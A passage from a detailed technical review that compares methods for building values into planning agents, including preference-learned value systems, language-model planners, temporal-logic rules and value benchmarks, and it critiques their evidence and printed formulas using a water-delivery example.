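2. Work out a policy for that reward. The policy is "soft", meaning that it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one.
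3. Calculate how often this policy would take each action in each state, and compare that with how often the agent does.
4. If the agent collects more of some value than the policy does, raise that value's weight, and if it collects less, lower the weight. Then return to step 1.

The researchers tried both tasks in two simulations, without human data. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise can evacuate people, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, prepare equipment, gather information or change floors. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives whatever the consequences. Evacuating an occupied area earns the full 1.0 for proximity. Gathering information the firefighter doesn't already have earns 1.0 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity.

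The second simulation, Roadworld, has 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai. Drivers weigh sustainability, efficiency and comfort, and faster roads are less comfortable.

To learn the groundings, the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. They then tested the learned functions on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories under various weights. The functions ranked at least 98.7% of the pairs correctly for the firefighters and 100% for the drivers. The perfect score means little, because the network's three inputs were fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, and each true function was one of them. Collecting this much data would also be a problem outside a simulation, since an expert who spent one minute per comparison would need 167 hours to grade 10,000 pairs.

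The target can be wrong. The researchers describe evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but their printed formula deducts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is *good*. A program that learns from comparisons based on this formula will reproduce the mistake, and the accuracy test will count the mistake as correct.

In the firefighter simulation, the program recovered all the agents' weights to within 0.002. This was a best case, because the program calculated the frequencies in step 3 from each agent's exact policy. With real people, it would have to estimate those frequencies from a limited record. The policies are also fairly similar. Over 50 actions, a firefighter who cares only about proximity scores 4.3 for professionalism, and one who cares only about professionalism scores 4.9.

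### Which functions fit the data equally well?

For the drivers, the learned policies matched the true ones perfectly, but some of the weights were wrong. The weights are listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
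| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The second driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the program gives that value a weight of 0.15. The researchers explain that roads which save time also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. In their results, the driver with weights 0, 0.33 and 0.67 and the driver with equal weights have almost identical average scores on all three values (−6.80, −8.99 and −4.82), so the scores give little basis for telling the two drivers apart.

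This doesn't matter for predicting routes on the same map, but it would if a city used the weights to report how much its drivers care about the environment, or if conditions changed. For example, if a new fuel tax or a switch to electric cars broke the link between time and fuel, drivers who used to behave alike could start to behave differently, and the learned weights might predict the wrong routes.

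Choices also don't show how an agent ranks the options it rejects. If an agent with three options always picks the first, any reward that scores the first highest fits, however it scores the other two. The researchers therefore learn the grounding from comparisons, which can include pairs of mediocre trajectories.

Comparisons reveal only differences between totals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the network fits every y exactly, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned totals differ from the true ones by a single constant. This constant doesn't affect the ranking of those trajectories. But suppose they all have 50 steps and the network overrates every step by 0.1. Each total is then 5 too high, which the comparisons can't reveal. If an agent later compares a 50-step mission with a 100-step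 one, the longer mission gets an undeserved advantage of 5. In the firefighter test, the researchers limited this problem by building the true range of rewards, −1 to 1, into the network.

Under the stricter assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 suitably varied trajectories determine the rewards exactly, which removes the constant. With the three road features, four routes would be enough. In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether the rewards have this form.

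Multiplying the functions for all values by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, but multiplying only one of them changes the trade-offs, as the fuel example showed.

The comparisons may also fail to determine the scores of single states. Suppose every trajectory in the data passes through states X and Y once each or through neither. The comparisons can then determine at most the sum of the two rewards, so the program could give X 0.9 and Y 0.1, or the reverse. The mean over a whole trajectory would be correct either way, but a minimum score for each state could reject the good state and accept the bad one.

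### Groups with different priorities

Learning a separate value system for every person takes a lot of data, but learning a single one for everybody hides disagreement. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which the Madrid group and two Australian co-authors presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, proposes a compromise. Its program learns one grounding for a society, sorts the people into groups with similar priorities, and learns a policy for each group.

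Each person sees pairs of trajectories and says which is better with respect to each value, and which is better overall. "Neither" is allowed, and nobody has to supply a degree. The researchers judge the result by how often two rankings disagree about a pair:

- *Coherence* is the share of comparisons on which the learned meaning of a value agrees with people's answers, averaged over people.
- *Representativeness* is the same for overall preferences, comparing each person with their group's value system.
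- *Conciseness* is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree.

The program looks for the grounding with the highest coherence, and for groups and weights that minimise (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). Splitting a group in two tends to lower conciseness, so it reduces this ratio only if it improves the predictions enough to compensate.

The algorithm, SVSL-P, first estimates the grounding and the groups from a fixed set of answers. In each round after that, an agent tries out policies for the current groups, and some of the people compare trajectories it has just produced. The algorithm then moves each person to the group that best predicts their answers, updates the grounding and the weights, and improves the policies. A single network can produce the policies for every group because it takes the weights as an input.

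The researchers tested this on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, with 15 simulated people who had five different value systems, and on a car simulation, with 28 people who had 14 value systems. The values in the car simulation were achievement (reaching the destination), safety for pedestrians and comfort on bumpy roads. The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods in both simulations. SVSL forms groups from the fixed answers alone. PbMORL, an existing algorithm, collects answers about new trajectories but doesn't group people, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced weights and assigned each person to the nearest fit.

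The "worst loss" in the table is roughly the most a person could lose, whatever their weights, by having to use one of the learned group policies instead of the best known policy. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Firefighters: SVSL | Firefighters: PbMORL | Firefighters: SVSL-P | Car: SVSL | Car: PbMORL | Car: SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
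| Lowest coherence of any value | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Worst loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

SVSL-P usually found four groups of firefighters and sometimes all five. In the car simulation it found four to six groups for the 14 value systems. It had the best representativeness and coherence in both simulations and the smallest worst loss, although its differences in loss from PbMORL in the car simulation were small compared with the variation between runs.

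In the firefighter experiment, SVSL predicted 92% of the overall preferences in a test set, the same as PbMORL, yet the policies trained on its scores were useless. The researchers put this down to rewards that didn't generalise to the situations the agents got into. Planning with learned scores makes such errors worse, because the planner searches for the trajectories with the highest scores, including those that the scoring function overrates. Asking people about the trajectories the planner produces gives them a chance to correct those scores.

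In the car results, SVSL-P predicted overall preferences correctly 91% of the time, but its function for comfort matched people's judgments on only 75% of comparisons. Overall predictions can therefore be accurate even when the function for one value is partly wrong. A passenger who asked why the car rated a route as comfortable might get a bad answer.

People give no degrees, so their choices don't fix the scale of the scores. Doubling all the safety scores and halving every group's weight on safety would leave each group's ranking unchanged. The weights alone can therefore show that one group gives safety more weight than another does, but not that a group cares more about safety than about comfort.

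The researchers list some weaknesses. SVSL-P sometimes learned two value systems that led to the same policy. In the firefighter simulation, only 47% of the group policies were among the true best trade-offs, though most came close. The researchers also want to reduce the number of questions. All the simulated people shared one grounding by construction, so the tests couldn't show what happens when people mean different things by a value.

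Like the work on individual agents, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* learns only sums of per-step rewards, so it can't express turn-taking unless the state records earlier steps. If everyone says that AB and BA are fairer than AA and BB, the best-fitting sum still gives all four the same score, which wrongly implies that people are indifferent.

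### Asking a language model for the numbers

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by having a language model read the whole record of what has happened. Its system, ValuePlanner, controls a simulated household agent that has no task and must decide what to do.

The agent's persona is a list of weights on seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten. Zhang and colleagues split security into bodily and environmental security, kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement, and merged benevolence with conformity into "stewardship". They added "enrichment", the enjoyment of doing everyday things well. They dropped universalism, the value that covers fairness, because the agent lives alone.

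The score of a trajectory is a weighted sum of gains:

ΔV(τ) = Σ_t Σ_i w_i × ΔV_i(a_t | s_t, h_{t−1}),

where h_{t−1} is the history before step t. The history matters because repetition earns less and less. Wiping a dirty table counts as stewardship, but wiping it a tenth time should earn almost nothing. Context matters too, so reading a book earns more enrichment once the light is on. No one writes formulas for these gains. The model gets a paragraph describing each value and some rules such as diminishing returns, and it estimates the numbers.

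The agent plans in four stages.

1. A language model called the Generator reads the persona, the agent's hunger and energy, and a list of facts about the house. It proposes a sequence of subgoals, such as having a full cup.
2. A second model, the Critic, estimates the gain for each value and looks for a better plan. The Generator revises its proposal, and in the main experiments this happens four times.
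3. For each subgoal, a conventional planning program called Fast Downward finds a sequence of actions that achieves it, such as walking to the tap and turning it on.
4. After each subgoal, or if Fast Downward finds no plan, a language model revises the remaining subgoals.

The value scores influence only the choice of subgoals. Fast Downward doesn't use them, and the Critic weighs them in prose, so the final plan isn't guaranteed to score highest, or even higher than the previous plan. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure by Fast Downward as proof that a subgoal is impossible, but they stop it after 15 seconds, so in some cases it may just have run out of time.

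### Did ValuePlanner do better?

To compare systems, Zhang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, give every step of each finished trajectory a gain between −10 and 10 for each of the seven values. A program then applied the persona's weights to these gains and added them up. The researchers used five personas, each in two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted.

The four comparison methods also used language models. ReAct picks one subgoal at a time, Plan-and-Solve makes a single plan and sticks to it, Reflexion revises its plan after failures, and D2A chooses the best of three plans.

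| | Total value gain | Match with persona | Different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner has by far the highest total, but because gains add up, an agent can raise its total just by doing more. Each system's total divided by its number of different actions is between 1.0 and 1.2, with D2A slightly ahead. A mean gain per step would help show whether ValuePlanner chose better activities or just more of them.

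The Critic seems to account for ValuePlanner's advantage. Without it, the total was 12.4, close to the rivals' totals. Two rounds of criticism raised it to 14.6, and four rounds raised it to 17.1. But the Critic and the final judge use the same descriptions of the values, so ValuePlanner can revise its plan four times to meet standards very similar to the judge's. The extra rounds also use more computation, and a stricter comparison would have given the rivals the same amount.

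In another test, Zhang and colleagues switched off the revisions that follow successful subgoals and failures, and the total score rose from 17.1 to 18.3. They consider the failure rates comparable (3.0% with the revisions and 5.1% without), but still prefer the full system because they think it behaves more coherently and makes fewer redundant trips. If they are right, the total misses something they care about.

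The match with the persona measures whether a language model can infer the order of the agent's values from its behaviour, with 1 being a perfect match. ValuePlanner does no better than ReAct on this measure. The model was instructed to ignore the table of weights, which suggests that the table was in its input. If so, the model may have read the order from the table instead of inferring it from behaviour, and all five figures could be too high.

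The values also overlap. The description of environmental security mentions keeping the surroundings orderly, stewardship includes an organised living space, and enrichment includes tidying up before relaxing. Tidying a room can therefore produce gains in all three. This shared wording would by itself make gains in stewardship and environmental security rise together. Zhang and colleagues found that pattern, but took it as a sign that the system captures the structure of Schwartz's theory. The overlap also makes it hard to work out from an agent's behaviour which of these values it holds, as with time and fuel in Roadworld.

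### What can 13 judges confirm?

Zhang and colleagues checked the scores against human opinion in two studies. In the first, 13 participants compared pairs of trajectories that different systems had produced in the same situation. For each pair, they chose the trajectory that better fulfilled each of the seven values, and the better one overall. The study used 20 comparisons, repeated five times. The researchers describe the correlation between people's judgments and the model's scores as strong, but don't give a coefficient in the text.

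Twenty pairs are too few to measure agreement precisely. Suppose the model and the majority of people agreed on 16 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement would run from 56% to 94%, so the model could agree with the majority almost always or only slightly more often than a coin flip would. Even agreement on all 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 83%. Repeating the comparisons makes it clearer what people think about these 20 pairs, but doesn't add new pairs.

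How much the agreement means also depends on how difficult the pairs were and how often two participants agreed with each other. ValuePlanner's average total is more than twice ReAct's, and most people could probably see which of two such days was fuller. Agreement on easy pairs wouldn't show that a difference of 1 or 2 points means anything, though a planner may act on a difference that small.

The study asked people which trajectory was better, but not how much better. Agreement with their answers would therefore support the order of the scores but not their size. Size matters because the total adds gains from seven values. A model could rank every pair of trajectories correctly on each value and still exaggerate gains in hedonism threefold, which could change the plan for a persona that weighs pleasure against tidiness.

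In the second study, participants saw 16 ValuePlanner trajectories without the personas and ranked the agent's values. The 48 rankings, three per trajectory, were clearly more accurate than random ones, so the personas affect behaviour in ways people can see. However, random guessing is a weak baseline, because someone who gave the same sensible ranking every time might also beat it if the personas had enough in common.

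With this much evidence, a designer could reasonably use the model to filter out obviously poor plans for a household agent. To rely on it to choose between two good plans, the designer would need many more pairs, including close ones, and judges who say how large the differences are. For a value like equity in water distribution, the judges should include people from the village that gets the water last.

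## What do rival proposals measure instead?

Suppose the stocks in the two villages are again 40 / 20, and the operator has promised today's load to village A. Keeping the promise would make the stocks 60 / 20, while sending the load to B would make them equal, so a planner that scores only the stocks will break the promise.

Recording the broken promise in the state would help only if the designer also decided how much equality to give up for a kept promise. Rival methods start from something other than the state, and not all of them count the diverted load as wrong.

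### Topping up neglected values

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, give an agent a target for each value and track how well it is currently satisfied. Their example is a robot that orders meals for an elderly person. Each plan lists its effects, so choosing pizza raises the satisfaction of the user's desires by 20. Levels fall over time, which makes a value more urgent if the agent hasn't served it for a while. The agent picks the plan that minimises

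Σ_v sal(v) × ( max{T(v) − S(v), 0} )².

T(v) is the target level for value v, S(v) is its level after the plan, and sal(v) is how much the value matters for the current goal. A surplus adds nothing to the score, and shortfalls are squared, so one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones.

In the truck example, suppose equality and reliability each have a target of 100 and the same salience, and equality starts at 70. Diverting the load raises equality by 20 and lowers reliability by 30. Keeping the promise lowers equality by 20 and raises reliability by 10.

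| Reliability beforehand | Divert to B | Keep the promise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10² + 30² = 1,000 | 50² + 0² = 2,500 | Divert |
| 60 | 10² + 70² = 5,000 | 50² + 30² = 3,400 | Keep |

An operator with a good record may divert the load, while one who has recently let people down has to keep his word. This works well for values that need balancing over time, as in Cranefield and colleagues' example of a person on a diet who eats cake on his birthday but should preferably walk to the shop to get it. It works less well for promises. If the operator's reliability stood at 130, he could break this promise without penalty, but the people of A would hardly accept the promises he had kept to others as an excuse.

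Another weakness is that each plan's effect on a value is fixed. Delivering a load to B makes the villages more equal when the stocks are 40 / 20, but less equal when they are 40 / 40. A state score reflects this difference because it is calculated from the stocks, but with fixed effects the designer has to write a separate plan for each situation. Cranefield and colleagues also require that opposing values are never both important at the same time, which excludes many of the hard cases.

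Their published example doesn't match their formula. All targets are 100, and the levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that the solver chose pizza from a local shop. That plan leaves shortfalls of 53, 40 and 71.5, and the sum of their squares is 9,521. A frozen meal leaves shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65, for a sum of 6,554, so the solver should have chosen it. Toast also does better than the pizza, at 7,641. The formula, the levels or the program must differ from the printed version.

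### Judging the act itself

Another approach attaches the judgement to actions. For each value v and each action a in a given context, the designer supplies two numbers between −1 and 1: α_v⁺(a) for performing the action and α_v⁻(a) for omitting it. They have to satisfy

α_v⁺(a) × α_v⁻(a) ≤ 0,

so that no action is praiseworthy both to perform and to omit. Two numbers are necessary because an omission isn't always the mirror image of the act. Giving a stranger your own water is praiseworthy, but few people would blame you for not doing it.

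Designers use these numbers mainly to choose norms. An obligation promotes a value if the action is good to perform and bad to omit, and a prohibition promotes it if the action is bad to perform and good to omit. Designers can also add up the numbers along a plan. Suppose diverting a promised load gets −0.8 for honesty and +0.6 for equality, while not diverting it gets +0.5 and −0.3. With equal weights, diverting totals −0.2 and not diverting totals +0.2, so the operator should keep the promise.

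The honesty score doesn't depend on where the water ends up, which is how most people think about promises. (The context still has to record that a promise exists, so this approach doesn't remove the need for a good model.)

Equality is harder to attach to single acts. Sending the second load to A is unfair only because A also got the first. The total also depends on how the designer counts acts. If the truck brings B the same water in five small trips, the plan could earn the +0.6 for equality five times. The final stocks are the same, so a score of the final state wouldn't change. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' ethical reward also scores actions, so a designer who adopts it has to guard against the same double counting.

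### Values as formulas about the whole plan

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write each value as a formula that is either true or false of a whole trajectory. They use *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing how facts change over time. Each state is a list of facts, and four operators relate facts at different moments:

- Xφ ("next") means that there is a next state and φ is true in it.
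- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ is true now or at some later moment, and φ is true at every moment before that.
- Fφ ("eventually") means that φ is true now or at some later moment.
- Gφ ("always") means that φ is true now and at every later moment.

"Until" is enough to define the last two. If ⊤ is a statement that is always true and ¬ means "not", then Fφ = ⊤ U φ and Gφ = ¬(⊤ U ¬φ). (The printed definition of G leaves out the second "not". Read literally, a rule that a robot must always avoid danger would require danger at every moment.)

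Some rules for the truck look like this, where "toA" and "toB" mean that the latest load went to A or B:

- G ¬broken: the operator never breaks a promise.
- ¬toA U toB: A gets nothing until B has had a load.
- G (toA → ¬X toA): A never gets two loads in a row.
- F G equal: the stocks become equal at some point and stay equal to the end.

The third rule and its counterpart for B together express the turn-taking that no Markov reward could express for the bicycle. The designer doesn't have to add memory to the state, because the formula refers to more than one moment. In a plan that ends, the fourth rule is true exactly when the last state is equal, so it amounts to scoring only the final state.

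### Comparing plans level by level

Grandi and colleagues arrange the values in levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ω_m, with the most important first. Sat(Ω_k, π) is the set of values at level k that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is better than π₁ if there is a level k where

Sat(Ω_k, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ω_k, π₂), and Sat(Ω_j, π₁) = Sat(Ω_j, π₂) for every j < k.

Two plans are compared level by level, from the top down, until they differ. If one plan satisfies every value at that level that the other does, and at least one more, it ranks higher regardless of the lower levels. This comparison is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other violates, the two are incomparable. A variant counts the satisfied values at each level instead, which makes any two plans comparable.

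Diverting the load satisfies F G equal and violates G ¬broken, and keeping the promise does the opposite. The operator should keep the promise if promises are on the first level and equality is on the second, and divert the load if the order is reversed. If both are on the same level, the plans are incomparable, or tied if plans are compared by the number of formulas they satisfy.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* works through the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When somebody blocks its way, the robot can either ask them to move, which takes time, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, also dangerous.

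| | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: never dangerous | Yes | Yes, unless near the theatre |
| Level 2: never annoying | Yes | No |
| Goal: arrive | Yes | Yes |
| Goal: arrive without delay | No | Yes |

The robot's two goals form their own level, and the designer chooses its position, which Grandi and colleagues call the robot's degree of morality. With the goals at the bottom, the plans tie on danger, and asking ranks first because it does better on annoyance. For an urgent delivery, the designer can move the goals above annoyance, and then sounding the horn ranks first because it achieves both goals. Near the theatre, asking ranks first in both cases. Grandi and colleagues advise against ever putting this robot's goals above the rule about danger.

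This makes decisions easy to explain, because whenever one plan beats another, the designer can point to the value or set of values that decided it. Decisions based on a weighted average of several scores rarely have such a short explanation.

Comparing two given plans also takes only polynomial time. It is much harder to find out whether any plan satisfies all the values, or whether some plan beats the current one. Grandi and colleagues prove that both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete, so adding values doesn't make it harder in this sense.

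The main weakness, which Grandi and colleagues acknowledge, is that the logic doesn't suit values that a plan can satisfy by degrees. F G equal is false at both 40 / 39 and 40 / 0. A designer could replace it with several thresholds, such as final truck ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and count how many the plan reaches, but that count would itself be a state score with four possible values.

Once the operator has broken one promise, the rule G ¬broken ("never break a promise") is false for the rest of the plan, so breaking ten more doesn't make the plan any worse by that rule. A state score that counted broken promises would fall with each one.

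### When other agents act too

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, by Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), extends the method to several agents with shared values. Formulas can now mention actions as well as facts, so the same language covers rules about both conduct and results. They argue for ranking values by priority rather than weighting them, so that many lesser values, such as politeness, can never together override safety.

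Their example is a robot that hands out toys to two children, Adam and Beth. In order of priority, each child should end up with a toy, nobody should take a toy from anybody else, and the children should end up with equally many. If the robot has only one toy, it can't satisfy all of these, and the best plan is to give the toy to one child. If equality and "a toy each" swap places in the order, the best plan is to keep the toy, so that neither child has one. Levelling down is therefore a problem for the logical approach too.

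An agent that doesn't know what the others will do can't predict a single trajectory. Grandi and colleagues define four ways to judge its plan:

- *Optimistic comparison* looks at the best outcome each plan could lead to.
- *Pessimistic comparison* looks at the worst.
- An agent is *actively blameworthy* for violating a value if some joint plan would have satisfied it, but nothing the others do can save it once the agent follows its own plan.
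- An agent is *passively blameworthy* if the others might act in such a way that the value is violated, and the agent could then have prevented this by acting differently.

Suppose a second driver can take a load to A, take one to B, or stay at home. The promise is now that someone will bring A a load today, and promises rank above equality.

| Second driver | First truck goes to B | First truck goes to A |
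|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 40 / 40, promise broken | 60 / 20, promise kept |
| Goes to A | 60 / 40, promise kept | 80 / 20, promise kept |
| Goes to B | 40 / 60, promise broken | 60 / 40, promise kept |

Under optimistic comparison, the plans are equally good, because the best outcome of each is a kept promise with unequal stocks. Under pessimistic comparison, going to A is better. If the first driver goes to B, he is passively but not actively blameworthy for the broken promise, because the second driver could still have kept it. If he goes to A, he is actively blameworthy for the inequality, because nothing the second driver does could make the stocks equal.

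Grandi and colleagues show why optimism and pessimism aren't enough. If several agents could empty a shared bin, an optimist has no reason to do it, because in the best case somebody else will. In the example with the toys, a pessimist is indifferent between all plans, because in the worst case the children undo whatever the robot does. Blame distinguishes between the options in both examples. But Grandi and colleagues don't say how to rank plans by blame, so the truck driver would still have to compare active blame for inequality with passive blame for a broken promise. Checking any of the four criteria is again PSPACE-complete.

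None of the criteria uses probabilities, so a second driver who almost always serves A counts the same as one who hardly ever does. Weighting the state scores by probability would distinguish the two.

### Which decision could one defend afterwards?

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) combine probabilities with moral theories that may conflict. One theory might add up well-being, and another might forbid any chance of breaking the law. The designer ranks the theories and may rank several equally.

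They adapt a procedure called *hypothetical retrospection* from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. One imagines every way a decision could turn out and asks whether one could still defend it, given what one knew at the time. For each theory, there is an objection to an outcome of policy π if some other policy meets two conditions:

1. It could have led to an outcome that is better according to the theory.
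2. It also had the better expected result beforehand.

An objection to a policy π no longer counts if a higher-ranked theory favours π. The *non-acceptability* of π is the sum, over all the theories, of the probability that π leads to an outcome open to objection under that theory. The preferred policy is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that rain will fill both tanks to their limit of 60, wherever the truck goes. One theory is about equal stocks, the other is about keeping promises, and they have the same rank. If the truck goes to A, there is an objection only if it doesn't rain, so the non-acceptability is 0.8. If the truck goes to B, the operator breaks his promise whether or not it rains, so the non-acceptability is 1.0. He should therefore keep his promise and send the truck to A. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to decide how many litres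 a promise is worth.

The drawback is that the size of a loss doesn't affect the figures. They would still be 0.8 and 1.0 if B's tank were empty instead of holding 20 litres per person. A probability-weighted state score could distinguish a mild inequality from a village without water, if its formula scored those states differently.

Kolker and colleagues test the method on an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. In a small version, Hal dies with probability 0.84 if he waits. If he steals, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, counting both people. When well-being and a ban on stealing have the same rank, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing one of 1.0, so Hal should wait. (These figures count an outcome once for each theory that objects to it. The printed formula counts every opposing argument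 separately, which would raise the figure for stealing to 3.0. On that reading, splitting one possible outcome into two could change which policy wins.)

In a larger version, Hal can act every ten minutes and has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. The planner recommends stealing when his life and Carla's have the same rank, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban on stealing raises this to 0.237 but doesn't change the recommendation. The increase of 0.128 is the chance that Hal avoids arrest (0.8) and survives two steps (0.4 each). He usually dies before he can steal anything, so the ban seldom leads to an objection. If Carla's life ranks first, the planner recommends that Hal wait.

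Kolker and colleagues also tried a rule that permits stealing if Hal pays, and non-acceptability fell to 0.147. But according to their results table, they also ranked Carla's life below Hal's in that run. That change alone had reduced the earlier figure from 0.109 to 0, so the payment may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

All runs took less than 60 milliseconds, but the model had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

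### Grading the whole record

The operator might have phoned A to explain before he diverted the load. The call moves no water, and a designer could easily forget to include it in a state, a formula or a list of actions. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model read the record of everything an agent did and grade it. The agents it tests are software agents also built on language models.

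The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments from 16 domains. Each task contains an unstated conflict between two values. The values come from 28 systems, mostly psychological questionnaires, with 332 dimensions in total. Every task includes two reference trajectories, one for each value, with checkpoints that show what favouring that value looks like.

The checkpoints become items in a rubric. Each item has a weight wᵢ and describes the behaviour that earns 0, 1 or 2 points. If yᵢ is the number of points, the agent's adherence to a value in that task is

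A = R × Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / (2 Σᵢ wᵢ),

where R sets the scale. For the truck, a rubric for promise-keeping might give a weight of 1 to checking for earlier promises, 1 to warning A and 2 to delivering the load. An operator who checks (2 points), warns A too late (1 point) and diverts the load (0 points) gets 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 if R is 10. A second rubric scores the same trajectory for equality, where he would do well.

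The two scores show only which value the operator favoured. Dong and colleagues intend this, and treat both values symmetrically to avoid building in a moral standard for which he should have favoured. They then use the Bradley-Terry model to turn an agent's results on many tasks into a ranking of its values.

An automated pipeline produced the material, and psychologists reviewed all of it. They cut the 450 candidate environments to 394 and checked every task against six criteria, such as whether the conflict is substantial and whether the two reference trajectories lead to visibly different behaviour. They then proofread the rubrics and rewrote unsound items.

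Dong and colleagues collected more than 60,000 trajectories from 14 models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. The models had fairly similar priorities. In one set of five moral values, loyalty had the highest average adherence, at 8.01, and fairness came third, at 6.11. In a set of 14 everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for every model.

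The harness also affected scores. Dong and colleagues compared 93 scores for three models across the four harnesses, and 74% of them varied by more than 1 point. They consider this comparable to the differences between model families, which they put at 0.33 to 1.25 points. But this doesn't show that the harness matters as much as the model, because the figures for model families are differences between averages over all the values in a set, and averages vary less than single scores. On purity alone, two models in the same harness scored 3.27 and 8.40.

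They also tried to impose a new order of five values on three agents. With instructions in the prompt, an average of 1.3 values ended up in the intended place, hardly better than the 1.0 expected from a random order. With instructions stored as a "skill" in a harness, 3.7 did. This second figure uses the best of three harnesses for each agent, so it somewhat overstates the advantage.

A rubric can take account of the phone call and what the agent looked at before it acted. But the reference trajectories limit what the rubric rewards. An operator who asks A to release him from his promise may have found the best solution and still match few checkpoints on either side. A state score takes much less computation, and anyone who knows the stocks can recompute it. This matters when a planner has to compare thousands of plans. ValuePlanner does plan with a language model's judgements, but Dong and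 colleagues warn against using their own evaluations as a target for optimisation and want them to remain audits under human supervision.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it judges | Degrees? | Does history count? | How it settles conflicts between values | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State scores | The states a plan passes through | Yes | Only if the state records it | Weights, priorities or a product of scores | Low per state, but the number of plans grows exponentially with length |
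| Value levels | A plan's effects on the current level of each value | Yes | Through one running level per value | Large shortfalls count most | 0.23 seconds for one meal, with larger problems untested |
| Action judgements | Performing or omitting each action | Yes | Only through the context of the action | Weights or a ranking | Low per action, but somebody has to write every judgement |
| Temporal logic | Whether formulas are true of the trajectory | No, except through thresholds | Yes | Levels of priority | Polynomial for comparing two known plans, PSPACE-complete for checking whether a better one exists |
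| Conflicting theories | Every possible outcome of a policy | Only to rank results within a theory | If a theory tracks it | A ranking of theories, then the lowest non-acceptability | Probably exponential |
| Rubrics | The full record of behaviour | Yes | Yes | It doesn't, and only reports which value the agent favoured | A language model has to read every trajectory |

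## How can one tell whether a score measures the value?

Any of these methods can work exactly as designed and still get the value wrong. For state scores, it is easy to confuse three claims:

- The planner finds plans with high scores.
- The score has certain mathematical properties, such as obeying the transfer principle.
- People would call the states with higher scores more equitable.

Validating a score means finding evidence that it measures the value. A simulation showing that a planner reaches high scores does not provide that evidence, and neither does a proof that a formula has some property. In one test of the water agents, ADQL had a higher mean score than ε-CADQL, but the villagers might still find the distribution under ε-CADQL fairer.

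Barez and Torr suggest testing their alignment measure on data from the European Values Study. Such a survey could help a designer choose weights, because respondents say what matters to them. But it couldn't show whether the score for 60 / 20 is correct.

### Measuring something nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a method from the social sciences. A *construct* is something researchers can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, which they infer from income, education and occupation. Equity is also a construct. A gauge can measure the litres in each tank, but the equity of the distribution has to be inferred from those amounts, and 1 − G is a proposal for how to do so.

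A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result while the construct, the thing being measured, stays the same. It has *construct validity* if the result means what it is supposed to mean. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models that grade text, links poor reliability to random errors and poor validity to systematic ones. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree.

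| Aspect | Question | Possible evidence about 1 − G |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do repeated measurements agree? | Scores from separate gauge readings and different hours of the day |
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Villagers' reactions to a range of states and their scores |
| Content validity | Does the formula cover everything relevant and nothing else? | A list of what villagers think makes a distribution equitable, compared with the formula's inputs |
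| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Fairness ratings by people who don't see the scores |
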